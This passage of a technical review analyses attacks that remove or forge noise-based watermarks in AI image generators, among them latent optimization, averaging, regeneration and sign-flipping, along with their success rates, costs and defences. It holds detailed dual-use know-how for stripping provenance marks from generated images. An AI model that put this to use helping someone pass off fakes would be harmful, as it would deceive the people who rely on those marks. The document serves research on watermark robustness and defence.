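| PixArt-Σ | 18 | 0 | 75 | 14 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| FLUX.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.29 |

PSNR ended between 19 and 22 decibels. With 100 images, zero detections are compatible with a true detection rate of up to about 3%, so it is safer to say that optimization almost always removes the mark than that it always does.

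Tree-Ring marks disappeared fastest from FLUX.1, even though it looks like the hardest target because it has the least in common with the proxy. Müller and colleagues think the large difference between the two models' autoencoders is responsible. Tree-Ring also marks only one channel of the noise, so the mark starts out weaker in FLUX.1, which has sixteen channels, than in the other models, which have four.

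Jain and colleagues used the autoencoder from Stable Diffusion 1.4 to attack 200 images per setting from versions 1.4 and 2.0. They removed Tree-Ring from between 94% and 99% of the images, depending on how much change they allowed. Gaussian Shading was much harder to remove. On version 1.4, the mildest attack removed it from 11% of the images and the strongest from 70%. On version 2.0, the range was 12% to 59%. RingID and WIND survived in every image at every attack strength.

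They also tried real photographs in place of the blank image. This raised the highest success rate against Gaussian Shading to 81%, but damaged the picture much more. At roughly equal damage, the blank image did slightly better (70% versus 65% on version 1.4). Against RingID and WIND, photographs removed at most 2% of the marks.

### Why the results for Gaussian Shading disagree

The two papers differ in what the attacker has, the attack's goal, and how much the attack is allowed to change the image. They also tested different target models, so their numbers cannot be used to determine which difference matters most.

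Zhu, Wang and Gao (2026), in *Towards Robust Content Watermarking Against Removal and Forgery Attacks*, ran both attacks on Stable Diffusion 2.1. They also tested the older averaging attack, which estimates a shared pattern from many images, and their own watermarking scheme, ISTS. ISTS uses a Tree-Ring-like pattern and varies its position, and when during generation the provider inserts it, based on the image's content. The table gives the percentage of 100 attacked images that each detector still identified as watermarked at a false-positive rate of 1%. Without an attack, every detector identified all its watermarked images.

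| Scheme | Reversing the noise | Moving towards a blank image | Averaging 100 image pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree-Ring | 0 | 34 | 8 |
| RingID | 1 | 100 | 16 |
| Gaussian Shading | 0 | 100 | 1 |
| SEAL | 0 | 37 | 65 |
| ISTS | 18 | 85 | 70 |

The comparison exaggerates the gap between the first two attacks. Zhu and colleagues gave the noise-reversing attack the provider's own model as its proxy, which a real attacker would rarely have, and ran the blank-image attack only at its mildest setting. The original papers still support the same conclusion, because reversing the noise also worked with unrelated proxies and the blank-image attack failed on RingID even at full strength. RingID therefore survived the tests by Jain and colleagues more because the blank-image attack is limited than because the scheme is strong.

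The amount of image damage allowed explains only part of the disagreement. Müller and colleagues removed every Gaussian Shading mark from the Stable Diffusion XL images at an LPIPS of about 0.14, while Jain and colleagues removed about 12% at 0.13. PSNR was lower for Müller's noise-reversing attack, at 23 decibels compared with 33 to 34 for Jain's. But small shifts of edges, which are typical of changes made in the latent, lower PSNR, so this gap doesn't establish that the more successful attack simply did more damage.

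The remaining factor is the attack's objective, which determines the access the attacker needs. The majority vote in Gaussian Shading tolerates many wrong signs in the recovered noise. An attack that tracks this noise gets feedback on each sign and can continue until the vote fails. An attacker with only an autoencoder can measure how far the latent has moved but not how many signs have changed.

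Another explanation, proposed by Jain and colleagues, is that Gaussian Shading, RingID and WIND put a stronger signal into the noise than Tree-Ring does, and that a strong signal is easy to copy in part but hard to erase completely. This fits their own results but not those of Müller and colleagues, where Gaussian Shading disappeared sooner than Tree-Ring on three of the four models. A likely reason is that Tree-Ring's key takes up only about 2% of the noise, so it contributes little to the distance that the noise-reversing attack minimizes. The Tree-Ring detector also ran at a false-positive rate of 1%, so it could flag an image on much weaker evidence than a Gaussian Shading detector set to one in a million.

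A discrepancy remains for Tree-Ring, because at the same mild setting Jain and colleagues still detected 5% to 6% of the attacked images and Zhu and colleagues detected 34%. The scoring rules should have given Jain and colleagues the higher detection rate. They counted a mark as removed only if the p-value rose above 0.05, whereas Müller and colleagues found that a false-positive rate of 1% corresponds to a p-value of about 0.02 on most models. An image with a p-value of 0.03 would therefore count as detected under Jain and colleagues' rule but as removed at the 1% false-positive rate. The true success rate of the mild attack on Tree-Ring is uncertain, although both groups found that it removes most of the marks.

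Jain and colleagues present the Stable Diffusion 1.4 autoencoder as a stand-in for one that the attacker does not have. However, Müller and colleagues found that the autoencoders of versions 1.5 and 2.1 produce very similar latents. Those of versions 1.4 and 2.0 are probably just as close, so this was a mild test of using the wrong autoencoder.

### Attacks that learn from many images

Older removal attacks required more knowledge of the provider's system. In 2023 Nils Lukas and colleagues used a weaker model with the same architecture as the provider's to optimize a change to the image that moved the recovered key as far as possible from the original. They reported that the detector found 5.2% of the attacked Tree-Ring images at a false-positive rate of 1%. When Lin and Juarez repeated the attack on other images, the detector found 14.1%. They argue that if the provider's model is proprietary,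 an attacker is unlikely to have access to one with the same architecture. Müller and colleagues add that the attacker must also know exactly how Tree-Ring embeds its rings.

The averaging attack, published in 2024 by Pei Yang, Hai Ci and co-workers, uses no optimization. The attacker estimates the shared pattern by comparing averages of marked and unmarked images, then subtracts it from the target image. When Müller and colleagues tried this with 5,000 marked images, Tree-Ring detection fell to between 0% and 19% on the four models. On three of the models, the attack changed the images far less than latent optimization did, with an LPIPS below 0.05. With only 10 images, it worked less well and left visible distortions.

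The same attack removed none of the Gaussian Shading marks when Müller and colleagues used a new key for every image. They attribute earlier reports of success to tests that reused one key. Zhu and colleagues cut detection of Gaussian Shading to 1% with only 100 pairs of images, a result that would be expected if they reused a key and is hard to explain otherwise. Providers can therefore prevent averaging attacks by using a new key for each image, but this doesn't protect against an attack that needs only one image.

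Lin and Juarez combine learning from a collection with latent optimization. They requested 7,000 marked images from Stable Diffusion 2.1, took 7,000 real photographs of the same kinds of subject, and converted both sets to latents with the model's public autoencoder. They then trained a classifier to tell the two sets of latents apart, as a stand-in for the provider's detector. To remove a mark, the attacker adjusts the image's latent until the classifier labels it unmarked, then decodes it. The attack reduced the real detector's success on Tree-Ring images from 97% to 4% at a false-positive rate of 1%.

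The encoding step accounts for much of this. When Lin and Juarez trained the stand-in on pixels instead, the real detector still found the mark in 49% of the attacked images. Müller and colleagues tested a similar pixel-based attack, which left 75% to 100% of Tree-Ring marks detectable. A classifier trained on pixels can succeed by learning how generated images differ from photographs, and removing that difference leaves the mark intact. The remnants of the rings are easier to detect in the latent.

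The attack weakens when the attacker has the wrong autoencoder. The watermark remained detectable in 13% of images when the attack used the autoencoder from Stable Diffusion XL, and in 49% when it used a sixteen-channel autoencoder. Lin and Juarez argue that attackers will often have the right one, since developers commonly build new models around a published autoencoder and popular fine-tuning methods leave it unchanged. They note that Black Forest Labs, the company behind FLUX, provides access to its autoencoder. A more serious restriction is that the attack requires thousands of images that share a pattern. Lin and Juarez also tested it only on Tree-Ring.

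### A reversed mark is still a trace

An attack that aims at the negative of the original noise can overshoot. Zhu and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.0000 for Gaussian Shading after such an attack, meaning every attacked image scored as less marked than every ordinary image. Ordinary images do not systematically disagree with a secret key, so a provider could treat such a low score as a sign of tampering.

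Zhu and colleagues build this into ISTS as two-sided detection, which compares the recovered pattern with the key and with its negative and keeps the closer match. This raised the AUC of ISTS under the noise-reversing attack from 0.71 to 0.82. The practical improvement is small, since the full scheme still detected only 18% of the attacked images at a false-positive rate of 1%.

A provider could strengthen the Gaussian Shading check by also flagging images that match too few bits. With 100,000 users, the provider requires 182 matching bits out of 256. An unmarked image is just as unlikely to match 74 bits or fewer (29%), so flagging both extremes would double the false alarms. At the end of the attack by Müller and colleagues, the average match was 2% on the fine-tuned proxy, 19% on Stable Diffusion XL, 27% on PixArt-Σ and 34% on FLUX.1, so three of the four averages fall below the lower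 limit.

The check catches only attackers who continue until they reverse the mark. After a third of the run, the attacked images matched an average of 46% of the bits for Stable Diffusion XL and 54% for FLUX.1, much like unmarked images, and the detector found the mark in none of them. An attacker with access to the detector can stop as soon as it no longer finds the mark. An attacker without access must guess when to stop and may continue to be safe, which lowers image quality and risks reversing the mark. They could avoid reversing it by optimizing toward unrelated random noise instead of the negative.

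### What removal costs the attacker

A PSNR near 20 decibels indicates large errors, but whether a viewer would notice them depends on where they are. Müller and colleagues observe that their optimization mostly alters edges. Lettering and small faces change noticeably, while the outline of a dark object against a bright background looks almost the same. Conversely, one of the older attacks they tested kept PSNR above 31 decibels but covered the pictures with noticeable patterns, and it removed hardly any Gaussian Shading marks.

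The averages can also hide large differences between images. For Tree-Ring, Jain and colleagues report a PSNR of about 20 decibels at every strength, but the average size of their mildest changes to the version 1.4 images corresponds to about 27 decibels. The two figures are compatible if a few images changed drastically and most changed much less. Lin and Juarez report an LPIPS of 0.012, but theirs measures how much the attack changed the picture's distance from a real photograph of the same kind of subject. Two pictures can be equally far from a third and still differ greatly from each other, so the figure is not evidence that their attack is gentler than the others.

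LPIPS between the original and the attacked picture is the most useful of these scores, but it cannot replace human judgments. Both Müller and colleagues and Jain and colleagues rely on automatic scores and sample pictures, without a panel of viewers. The scores also don't account for the advantage their attackers gain because the public never sees the original. Without it for comparison, a viewer will not notice that a roof line has moved, but may well notice a distorted face.

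How much damage an attacker can accept depends on their purpose. Someone who wants to sell the picture as their own work can accept the least. A generated street scene or landscape passed off as a news photograph can lose some detail, particularly if it will circulate as a small, compressed image. A fake document needs legible text, and a fake portrait of a politician needs a convincing face. Müller and colleagues show that a forger can protect such areas by excluding them from the optimization and pasting the original pixels back in. In a removal attack, the protected area would keep its share of the mark, so this should work only if the area is small.

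Removing the mark takes much less optimization and damages the image less when the attacker's proxy closely resembles the provider's model. When the provider's model was a fine-tuned version of the proxy, Müller and colleagues reduced Gaussian Shading detection to 4% early in the run, with an LPIPS of 0.05 and a PSNR of 26 decibels. At the same point, the provider still detected 66% of the images from Stable Diffusion XL and 94% of those from PixArt-Σ. A company that builds its service on a lightly modified public model therefore makes its watermark easiest to remove without visibly damaging the image.

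Low attack success rates protect a provider less than they seem to. Jain and colleagues counted an image as a failure if the first attempt did not work, but an attacker can generate many images that suit their purpose and needs only one to succeed. If each attempt has an 11% chance and the attempts are independent, ten of them give about a 70% chance of at least one success. The attacker still needs access to the detector to find out which image succeeded.

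A full run of latent optimization by Müller and colleagues took 25 to 40 minutes per image on one data-centre graphics processor, and stopping after a third of it would take about 8 to 13 minutes. That is practical for a single deceptive picture but slow for thousands. Rotating or cropping a picture is quicker, but a detector that searches over rotations and crops, as WIND's does, can often still find the mark. The effect of latent optimization is harder to reverse. Optimization may not be necessary, however. Bao, Gao and colleagues (2026) report in *DRIFT* that they removed nine different watermarks in 98% to 100% of cases by regenerating the image, without optimizing anything for the individual picture.

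## Is optimization needed, or does regenerating the image suffice?

An attacker who only wants to remove a noise watermark can usually do so without optimization. They can regenerate the image by adding some noise to it and letting a public diffusion model rebuild it. This takes seconds and, with enough noise, defeats all the main schemes. But against the most resistant schemes it changes much of the picture, and it cannot forge a watermark.

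### Why regeneration seemed not to work

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Invisible Image Watermarks Are Provably Removable Using Generative AI*, developed the attack against marks that software adds to a finished image. The attacker encodes the image, adds Gaussian noise to drown the mark, and has a generative model clean up the result. They proved that any detector with a false-positive rate of $f$ must then miss at least this share of marked images:

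$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(1-f)-\frac{L\,D}{\sigma}\right)$$

Here $D$ is the distance between the marked image and its unmarked original, $L$ is the factor by which the encoder stretches or shrinks that distance, $\sigma$ is the amount of added noise, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. If $\sigma$ equals $LD$, a detector with a false-positive rate of 1% misses at least 91% of the marked images, even with the key. In experiments, the attack removed three of the four marks tested in over 99% of cases.

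The guarantee is useful only when $D$ is small. A noise watermark can change the whole picture, and adding enough noise to cover that difference would destroy the picture. The theorem therefore gives no useful guarantee that regeneration removes noise watermarks. It doesn't show that they survive either, because an attacker only has to reach a similar picture that the detector rejects, not restore an unmarked original.

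Zhao and colleagues tried regeneration on Tree-Ring, but the detector still found the mark in 99.8% to 100% of the images, and they suggested such watermarks as a possible defence. However, they tested Tree-Ring at only one noise level, while their attacks on other marks used levels up to more than three times as high. *WAVES* (2024), a benchmark of 26 attacks, tested a range of noise levels at a stricter false-positive rate of 0.1%. A single regeneration reduced Tree-Ring detection to 61% on average. Repeating it lowered detection further but clearly damaged the images.

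WIND appeared to survive regeneration much better. *Hidden in the Noise* reports that the detection rate was still very high after up to 50 rounds. Each round weakened the match between the recovered and the original noise, but even a faint match could be distinguished from chance.

### Rebuilding with fresh randomness

*SHIFT* (Bao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) attributes the earlier failures to the sampler. Zhao and colleagues add random noise once and then rebuild the image deterministically. The re-noised latent still contains the marked latent, at a reduced weight of $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}$, and a deterministic sampler turns each re-noised latent into exactly one image. The provider can run the sampler backwards along nearly the same path to the re-noised latent and recover what is left of the mark.

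SHIFT adds fresh noise at every rebuilding step, as the older DDPM sampler does. The model still steers each step towards a natural-looking image, but the provider cannot reverse the steps because it does not know the random numbers they used. The attacker needs one marked image and a public diffusion model, but not the key, the prompt or any gradient computation.

Bao and colleagues compared SHIFT with the two main optimization attacks on nine schemes, including SFW, which also uses the Fourier transform, and ROBIN, which adds its mark partway through generation. The table gives the percentage of images in which each attack defeated the detector, grouping the schemes by how much re-noising SHIFT needed.

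| Scheme | Re-noising needed | SHIFT | Reversing the noise | Moving towards a blank image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEAL | Little | 98 | 100 | 100 |
| SFW | Little | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| WIND | Little | 98 | 100 | 100 |
| PRC | Little | 97 | 100 | 100 |
| RingID | Moderate | 95 | 99 | 95 |
| ROBIN | Moderate | 98 | 100 | 79 |
| Tree-Ring | Much | 98 | 72 | 99 |
| GaussMarker | Much | 99 | 100 | 55 |
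| Gaussian Shading | Much | 97 | 100 | 4 |
| Mean | | 97.8 | 96.8 | 81.3 |

SHIFT's images also had the best FID, at 73, compared with 107 for the noise-reversing attack and 96 for the blank-image attack.

SHIFT's overall success rate is one point higher than the noise-reversing attack's only because of Tree-Ring. On the other eight schemes, the noise-reversing attack averaged 99.9% and SHIFT averaged 97.8%. Bao and colleagues measured a 72% success rate for the noise-reversing attack on Tree-Ring, but Müller and colleagues removed the watermark from at least 86% of images with the same attack. The lower figure may therefore partly reflect how Bao and colleagues ran it.

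### Were the detectors too easy to defeat?

Some of these results conflict with earlier ones. When Jain and colleagues ran the blank-image attack, it never removed RingID or WIND. In the SHIFT tests, the same attack removed RingID from 95% of images and WIND from all of them. SHIFT also removed WIND easily, even though WIND had survived 50 rounds of regeneration. A plausible explanation is that Bao and colleagues' detectors required a closer match than the original ones, which would make all three attacks look stronger.

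The detectors' thresholds probably affect the ranking too. WIND and Gaussian Shading both mark the entire noise array, so the same amount of re-noising should damage both watermarks about equally. WIND's direct comparison should detect traces at least as faint as Gaussian Shading's majority vote can. Yet WIND ranks among the weakest schemes and Gaussian Shading among the strongest. The PRC watermark's low rank is easier to explain, because its parity checks give a weaker signal.

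A trace of the original noise may remain even after strong regeneration. At the highest strength Bao and colleagues measured, the recovered noise was still 5% to 7% closer to the original than unrelated noise. This could be because the recovered values were less spread out than those of ordinary noise. If it instead reflects a remaining correlation, that correlation would be 0.10 to 0.14, which is more than ten standard deviations above chance for WIND's detector.

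The choice of re-noising strength also favoured SHIFT, because Bao and colleagues used the lowest strength that got past the detector for each scheme. An attacker who knows neither the scheme nor the detector's verdicts would have to use the strength needed for the most resistant watermark on every image. The paper also reports strengths inconsistently. Its example images for the PRC watermark use at least twice as much re-noising as its results table lists.

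The two quality scores can also miss changes to an image's content. FID compares whole collections of images, and CLIP measures how well an image fits its prompt, so a regenerated portrait could score well on both and still show a different person.

### A bound that never shrinks

Bao and colleagues also present a theorem that is meant to explain why SHIFT works. They compare the noise recovered from an attacked image with the noise that the same random steps would have produced if the marked latent had been absent. The mean squared difference is at most

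$$\Delta_t = L_Q^2\;C_t^2\;\bar\alpha_t\;\mathbb{E}\|z_0\|^2$$

where $C_t$ limits how much the rebuilding steps can magnify a difference, and $L_Q$ does the same for decoding, re-encoding and inversion. More re-noising lowers $\bar\alpha_t$, which should shrink the bound. The authors concede that $C_t$ generally grows at the same time, and that the balance depends on the model and its noise schedule.

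Their own definitions settle the matter. $C_t$ is a product with one factor for each step $s$, and each factor is at least $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_{s-1}/\bar\alpha_s}$. Multiplying these minimum values gives $1/\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}$, so

$$C_t^2\,\bar\alpha_t \ge 1$$

at every strength. The same calculation shows that the bound can only stay level or rise as the attacker adds noise. $L_Q$ is unlikely to help, because *On the Intrinsic Limited Robustness of Latent-Based Watermarking* derives a magnification limit above 1 for inversion alone. The measured success rates are evidence that SHIFT works, but the theorem adds nothing to them.

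### What DRIFT controlled for

Bao and colleagues revised the attack later in 2026 as DRIFT and tested directly whether fresh randomness matters. They compared three deterministic samplers with three random ones, using the same images, model and amounts of re-noising. The table shows how much re-noising was needed to hide the mark in half of the images, scaled so that the amount random rebuilding needed against Gaussian Shading is 100.

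| Scheme | Random rebuilding | Deterministic rebuilding |
|---|---|---|
| SEAL | 7 | 8 |
| SFW | 8 | 9 |
| WIND | 16 | 22 |
| PRC | 25 | 39 |
| ROBIN | 29 | 39 |
| Tree-Ring | 29 | 44 |
| RingID | 63 | 95 |
| GaussMarker | 81 | 124 |
| Gaussian Shading | 100 | 150 |

Random rebuilding needed 32% less re-noising on average than deterministic rebuilding, but deterministic rebuilding also reduced detection to 5% for eight of the nine schemes. Only Gaussian Shading stayed above 5% over the range tested. At the strengths that reduced detection to 5%, the random samplers' pictures were no better, with a PSNR 0.2 decibels lower on average. Regeneration can therefore work without fresh randomness. A simpler explanation for Zhao and colleagues' Tree-Ring result is that they used less than a third of the re-noising that deterministic samplers needed to hide even half of the Tree-Ring marks.

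Between the two papers, Tree-Ring dropped from the most resistant group to the middle, and RingID moved above it. This is partly because a few Tree-Ring images need much more re-noising than the rest before the mark is hidden. DRIFT hid the mark in 95% of Tree-Ring images with fairly little re-noising, but needed more than twice as much to reach its maximum of 98%. SEAL and SFW were the weakest schemes in both papers, while GaussMarker and Gaussian Shading were among the strongest.

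DRIFT also shows that using the same strength for every image lowers image quality. A setting strong enough for all nine schemes removed every mark, but the images had an average LPIPS of 0.53 and a PSNR of 14 decibels. Their FID was 137, worse than that of either optimization attack in the same comparison (114 and 105). When Bao and colleagues set the strength separately for each scheme, the attack succeeded in 97% of cases with an LPIPS of 0.19.

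The best version of DRIFT raises the strength until the detector no longer finds the mark, then restores some detail while checking that the mark stays undetected. This removed every mark with an LPIPS of 0.15 and an FID of 55, in about eight seconds per image. The optimization attacks had no such feedback from the detector, so the comparison favours DRIFT. An attacker without detector access could still adapt the strength to the scheme, because a classifier identified the scheme from the recovered noise, without any key, in 99.3% of 1,350 images when choosing among nine known schemes.

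The *DRIFT* paper is more careful about theory. Its authors acknowledge that their earlier type of bound applies equally to deterministic samplers, so it cannot prove that randomness helps. They add a limit on how much information the recovered noise can contain about the original noise. In bits, it is

$$\frac{d}{2}\log_2\!\left(1+\frac{\bar\alpha_t}{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,v\right)$$

where $d$ is the number of values in the latent and $v$ is their average variance. This limit does shrink with more re-noising, but it is very loose. With 16,384 values, $v=1$ and $\bar\alpha_t=0.5$, it allows 8,192 bits, or 32 times the length of a typical Gaussian Shading message. The original's share $\bar\alpha_t$ would have to fall to about 2% before the limit ruled out recovering all 256 bits.

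### Starting from new noise or a new viewpoint

A regeneration attack can also discard the marked latent altogether. *Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images* (2025), a survey, describes controllable regeneration, or CtrlRegen, which starts from entirely new Gaussian noise and uses additional networks to supply the original picture's content and layout. In principle this should erase any mark in the initial noise. But when Shamshad, Lukas and Nandakumar tested a variant called CtrlRegen+ in *RAVEN*, it did not do so reliably. The detector still found RingID in every image and read every bit of the Gaussian Shading messages, presumably because the variant keeps part of the marked latent.

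RAVEN rebuilds the scene as if the camera had moved slightly. In a test with 1,001 prompts, detection after this attack averaged 3% across six schemes, including Tree-Ring, RingID and ROBIN, at a false-positive rate of 1%, compared with 87% after ordinary regeneration and 58% after CtrlRegen+. RAVEN also reduced the share of correct Gaussian Shading bits to 55%, and it took about six seconds per image. Some of the drop in detection may come from the movement alone, and a detector that searches over small shifts might recover some of the marks.

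### What optimization still adds

Optimization can remove a mark while keeping closer to the original picture, provided that the attacker penalizes visible changes. Cao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MarkNull*, adjust the clean latent to minimize

$$\text{visible change}+\lambda\left(\theta-\frac{\pi}{2}\right)^2$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the adjusted latent and the noise that a proxy model recovers from the marked image. At a right angle the two are uncorrelated, so the attack has no reason to continue towards a reversed mark.

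Cao and colleagues compared MarkNull with other attacks on 100 images per scheme. After ordinary regeneration, the detector still read 99.7% of the Gaussian Shading bits correctly. MarkNull reduced this to 42% and preserved image quality better, scoring 4.11 against 3.94 on the paper's own combined quality scale. The noise-reversing attack, whose objective includes no penalty for visible change, scored only 3.34. MarkNull was less effective against Tree-Ring, which the detector still found in 43% of the images. The test favoured the attacker, because the proxy, Stable Diffusion 1.5, has an autoencoder very similar to that of the target, version 2.1.

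The regeneration in that comparison was mild, and Cao and colleagues did not include SHIFT or DRIFT. Results from separate papers suggest that optimization also changes images less than strong regeneration does against the most resistant schemes. Even with its strength adapted to each image, DRIFT changed Gaussian Shading images by an average LPIPS of 0.36 before it restored any detail. Müller and colleagues used optimization to remove the same watermark from all their Stable Diffusion XL images at an LPIPS of about 0.14. The images and models differed, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Against SEAL and SFW, DRIFT's LPIPS was below 0.08, so optimization has little room to do better.

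The difference between regeneration and optimization matters most for images that depend on fine details, such as forged documents and fake portraits. Re-noising destroys fine detail first, and the model then fills in something plausible, which may be different words or a different face. Optimization starts from the image itself and can penalize any change to it.

Speed used to be a strong argument for regeneration. Basic DRIFT takes about one second per image, compared with 25 to 40 minutes for a full run by Müller and colleagues, but MarkNull takes only five to ten seconds. Cao and colleagues trained a network that imitates MarkNull in half a second, but it left 70% of the Gaussian Shading bits correct on average, above the 65% that the detector needs.

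Regeneration does not help an attacker forge a watermark. It pushes the recovered noise towards a random array, which matches a given key only at the detector's false-positive rate. To put a particular provider's watermark on an image, the attacker has to steer the recovered noise towards that watermark, which latent optimization can do.

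## Is an undetectable watermark also hard to remove?

An undetectable watermark can still be easy to remove. Undetectability keeps outsiders from recognizing marked images, but an attacker who requested an image from the provider already knows it is marked. To remove the watermark, the attacker needs to know which small changes will make the detector fail. The PRC watermark stores its code in the signs of the noise, so the attacker can tell from the noise which changes to make. Researchers have tried to hide this information by applying a secret rotation to the noise, and have published proofs that an attacker then does little better than someone adding random noise. The proofs depend on how much the attacker can learn from the detector, and they do not cover one simple attack. They also measure damage to the noise, which does not reliably predict damage to the picture.

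### Two security games

Cryptographers often define security as a game between a challenger, who holds the secret key, and an adversary, who may use any efficient algorithm. *Removal Attack and Defense on AI-generated Content Latent-based Watermarking* (Lee, Fang and colleagues, 2025) defines both undetectability and resistance to removal this way.

The undetectability game has four steps:

1. The challenger draws a secret key.
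2. The adversary requests as many marked noise arrays as they like.
3. The challenger tosses a coin and hands over one more array, which is either marked or ordinary Gaussian noise.
4. The adversary guesses which it is.

A blind guess is right half the time. The watermark is undetectable if no efficient adversary does noticeably better:

$$\Big|\Pr[\text{correct guess}]-\tfrac12\Big|\le \mathrm{negl}(\lambda)$$

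Here $\lambda$ is the key length, and $\mathrm{negl}(\lambda)$ is a quantity that becomes vanishingly small as the key gets longer. Lee and Chang also define a weaker game, in which the adversary sees only a single array. If the provider reuses its encryption sequence, Gaussian Shading passes only the weaker game, while the PRC watermark is designed to pass both.

The removal game starts the same way, but the goal is different:

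1. The challenger draws a secret key.
2. The adversary collects marked arrays.
3. The challenger hands over a new marked array $Y$.
4. The adversary returns an altered array $Y'$ that lies within a distance $\varepsilon$ of $Y$.
5. The adversary wins if the detector no longer finds the mark in $Y'$.

The limit $\varepsilon$ is the distortion budget. For scale, an array of 16,384 Gaussian numbers has a length of about 128 (the square root of 16,384), and two unrelated arrays are about 181 apart.

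Every mark disappears under enough distortion, so a win means little by itself. Lee and colleagues therefore compare the adversary with a white-noise attacker, who adds random numbers without using any knowledge of the scheme. In the notation of Lee and Chang, a scheme is secure with factor $c$ if, for every budget,

$$\Pr[\text{adversary wins with } \varepsilon]-\Pr[\text{white noise wins with } c\,\varepsilon]\le \mathrm{negl}(\lambda)$$

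If $c=1$, the adversary gains nothing from studying the scheme. A larger $c$ allows them some advantage.

The detector accepts every marked array and also a region of similar arrays around it. The undetectability game tests whether anyone can tell where the marked arrays are, while the removal game tests whether anyone can find the smallest change that moves an array out of its region, which depends on the region's boundary.

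### Small numbers lie close to the boundary

A PRC detector accepts an array if enough of its signs are right. To make it fail, the attacker has to change many signs with as little distortion as possible. Changing 0.01 to −0.01 barely alters the array, unlike changing 2.0 to −2.0, so the attacker can reverse the signs of the smallest numbers without knowing the code. The result still looks like ordinary Gaussian noise, which is just as likely to contain −0.01 as 0.01.

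The saving is easy to calculate. To change a share $p$ of the signs, the attacker reverses all numbers between $-c$ and $c$, with $c$ chosen so that a share $p$ of the bell curve lies in that range. Each number moves by twice its own size, so the total distance is

$$2\sqrt{d\int_{-c}^{c}x^2\varphi(x)\,dx}$$

where $d$ = 16,384 and $\varphi$ is the bell curve. White noise that changes the same share of signs has a length of

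$$\sqrt d\,\tan(\pi p)$$

For $p$ = 2%, the attacker reverses the signs of the 328 numbers closest to zero, all of which lie within 0.025 of it. This moves the latent a distance of 0.52, compared with 8.1 for white noise. For $p$ = 10%, the attacker reverses the signs of 1,638 numbers, all within 0.126 of zero.

| Share of signs changed | Distance, smallest numbers reversed | Distance, white noise | Ratio |
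|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.52 | 8.1 | 15 |
| 5% | 2.1 | 20 | 10 |
| 10% | 5.9 | 42 | 7 |
| 31% | 32 | 188 | 6 |

Lee and colleagues report that their attack needs up to 15 times less distortion than white noise. As an example, they say that changing 5% of the signs takes a distance of about 3 with the attack and 45 with white noise. The formulas and the paper's own measurements both give about 2 and 20, a factor of about 10. In those measurements, a distance of 2 changed 4.9% of the signs. The factor of 15 is correct for changing 2% of the signs.

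However, changing 2% of the signs would rarely remove a mark. Lee and Chang estimated the error tolerance of a PRC code that fills half of Stable Diffusion 2.1's noise array, and it still decoded reliably with 31% of the signs wrong. At that error rate, the attacker's advantage over white noise is about sixfold.

Lee and colleagues also tried an attack that makes an even smaller change, moving the smallest numbers only just past zero. This halves the distance but leaves the array with far too many numbers close to zero. In their example, the model then produced a clearly worse picture, which they attribute to the unusual noise.

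### The attack on real images

Lee and colleagues tested the attack on images from Stable Diffusion 2.1, with three levels of attacker knowledge. In the first, the attacker knows the exact noise. In the other two, the attacker estimates it by inversion, with or without the original prompt. In all three, the attacker then alters the noise and regenerates the image. The table shows the percentage of 100 images from which each attack removed the PRC mark, for distortions of 8 and 12 on top of any inversion error.

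| Attacker's knowledge of the noise | White noise, 8 | Smallest numbers, 8 | White noise, 12 | Smallest numbers, 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 3 | 12 | 14 | 17 |
| Estimated with the prompt | 4 | 25 | 17 | 43 |
| Estimated without the prompt | 3 | 31 | 14 | 43 |

Surprisingly, the attack worked better with estimated noise than with the exact noise. Lee and colleagues explain that the detector also uses an estimate, so an attacker who inverts the image works from nearly the same numbers. Error from the extra inversion can't explain the difference alone, because white noise did no better with estimated noise than with exact noise.

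The geometry also helps explain why knowing the exact noise is a disadvantage. When the provider inverts an unaltered image at the usual guidance setting, it already misreads about 14% of the signs, mostly those of small numbers. If inversion errors behave like random noise, the detector reads the signs of the smallest numbers little better than chance. Reversing the signs of the smallest 16% of the numbers, which takes a distortion of 12, would then raise the share of wrong signs only from about 14% to 17%.

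Gunn and colleagues' PRC detector adds some protection because it gives little weight to recovered numbers near zero. Lee and colleagues counted a mark as removed when the provider could no longer read a particular message, and making a message unreadable is easier than preventing detection.

The attack changed the pictures moderately. Lee and colleagues measured structural similarity (SSIM), which compares local patterns of brightness and contrast and equals 1 for identical images. When the attacker estimated the noise without the prompt, SSIM was 0.92 at a distortion of 8 and 0.83 at 12. White noise of size 12 lowered it to 0.73.

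The boundary attack is much weaker than attacks that optimize or regenerate the image, both of which removed the PRC mark from at least 97% of images in tests by Bao and colleagues. It matters mainly because it shows that undetectability is not enough to prevent removal. It needs no optimization and no collection of marked images, and it works on a scheme whose marked noise is supposed to be indistinguishable from ordinary noise.

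### Hiding the boundary with a secret rotation

Lee and colleagues propose a defence that mixes all the numbers in the array together. The provider draws a secret matrix $A$ at random from all possible rotations of 16,384-dimensional space. (This rotation scrambles the noise and has nothing to do with turning the picture.) The provider creates the marked array $X$ as before but generates the image from

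$$Y = XA$$

To check an image, the detector recovers the noise and multiplies it by the transpose $A^\top$ to undo the rotation. Rotating Gaussian noise doesn't change its distribution, so the defence affects neither image quality nor undetectability.

Each number in $Y$ is now a mixture of all the numbers in $X$. A small number in $Y$ no longer points to a sign that would be easy to change. If the attacker adds a change $\eta$, the detector sees

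$$(Y+\eta)A^\top = X+\eta A^\top$$

The change keeps its length, but the attacker does not know its direction relative to the code.

Lee and colleagues present a proof that no efficient attacker can then do noticeably better than white noise with the same budget. It makes the following assumptions:

- The original watermark is undetectable, even to someone with many marked arrays.
- The provider draws the rotation uniformly at random and keeps it secret.
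- The detector is "well-behaved", meaning that it accepts everything within a fixed number of sign changes of a marked array.
- The attacker sees marked images but cannot query the detector.

The proof allows the attacker to recover the initial noise exactly, which is more than a real attacker could do.

Undetectability is still useful here. The argument begins with an ideal watermark whose signs are truly random, so marked arrays contain no information about the rotation. In practice, a pseudorandom code replaces the random signs. If an attacker did better against the code than against the ideal version, that difference could be used to tell the code from random signs, which undetectability rules out.

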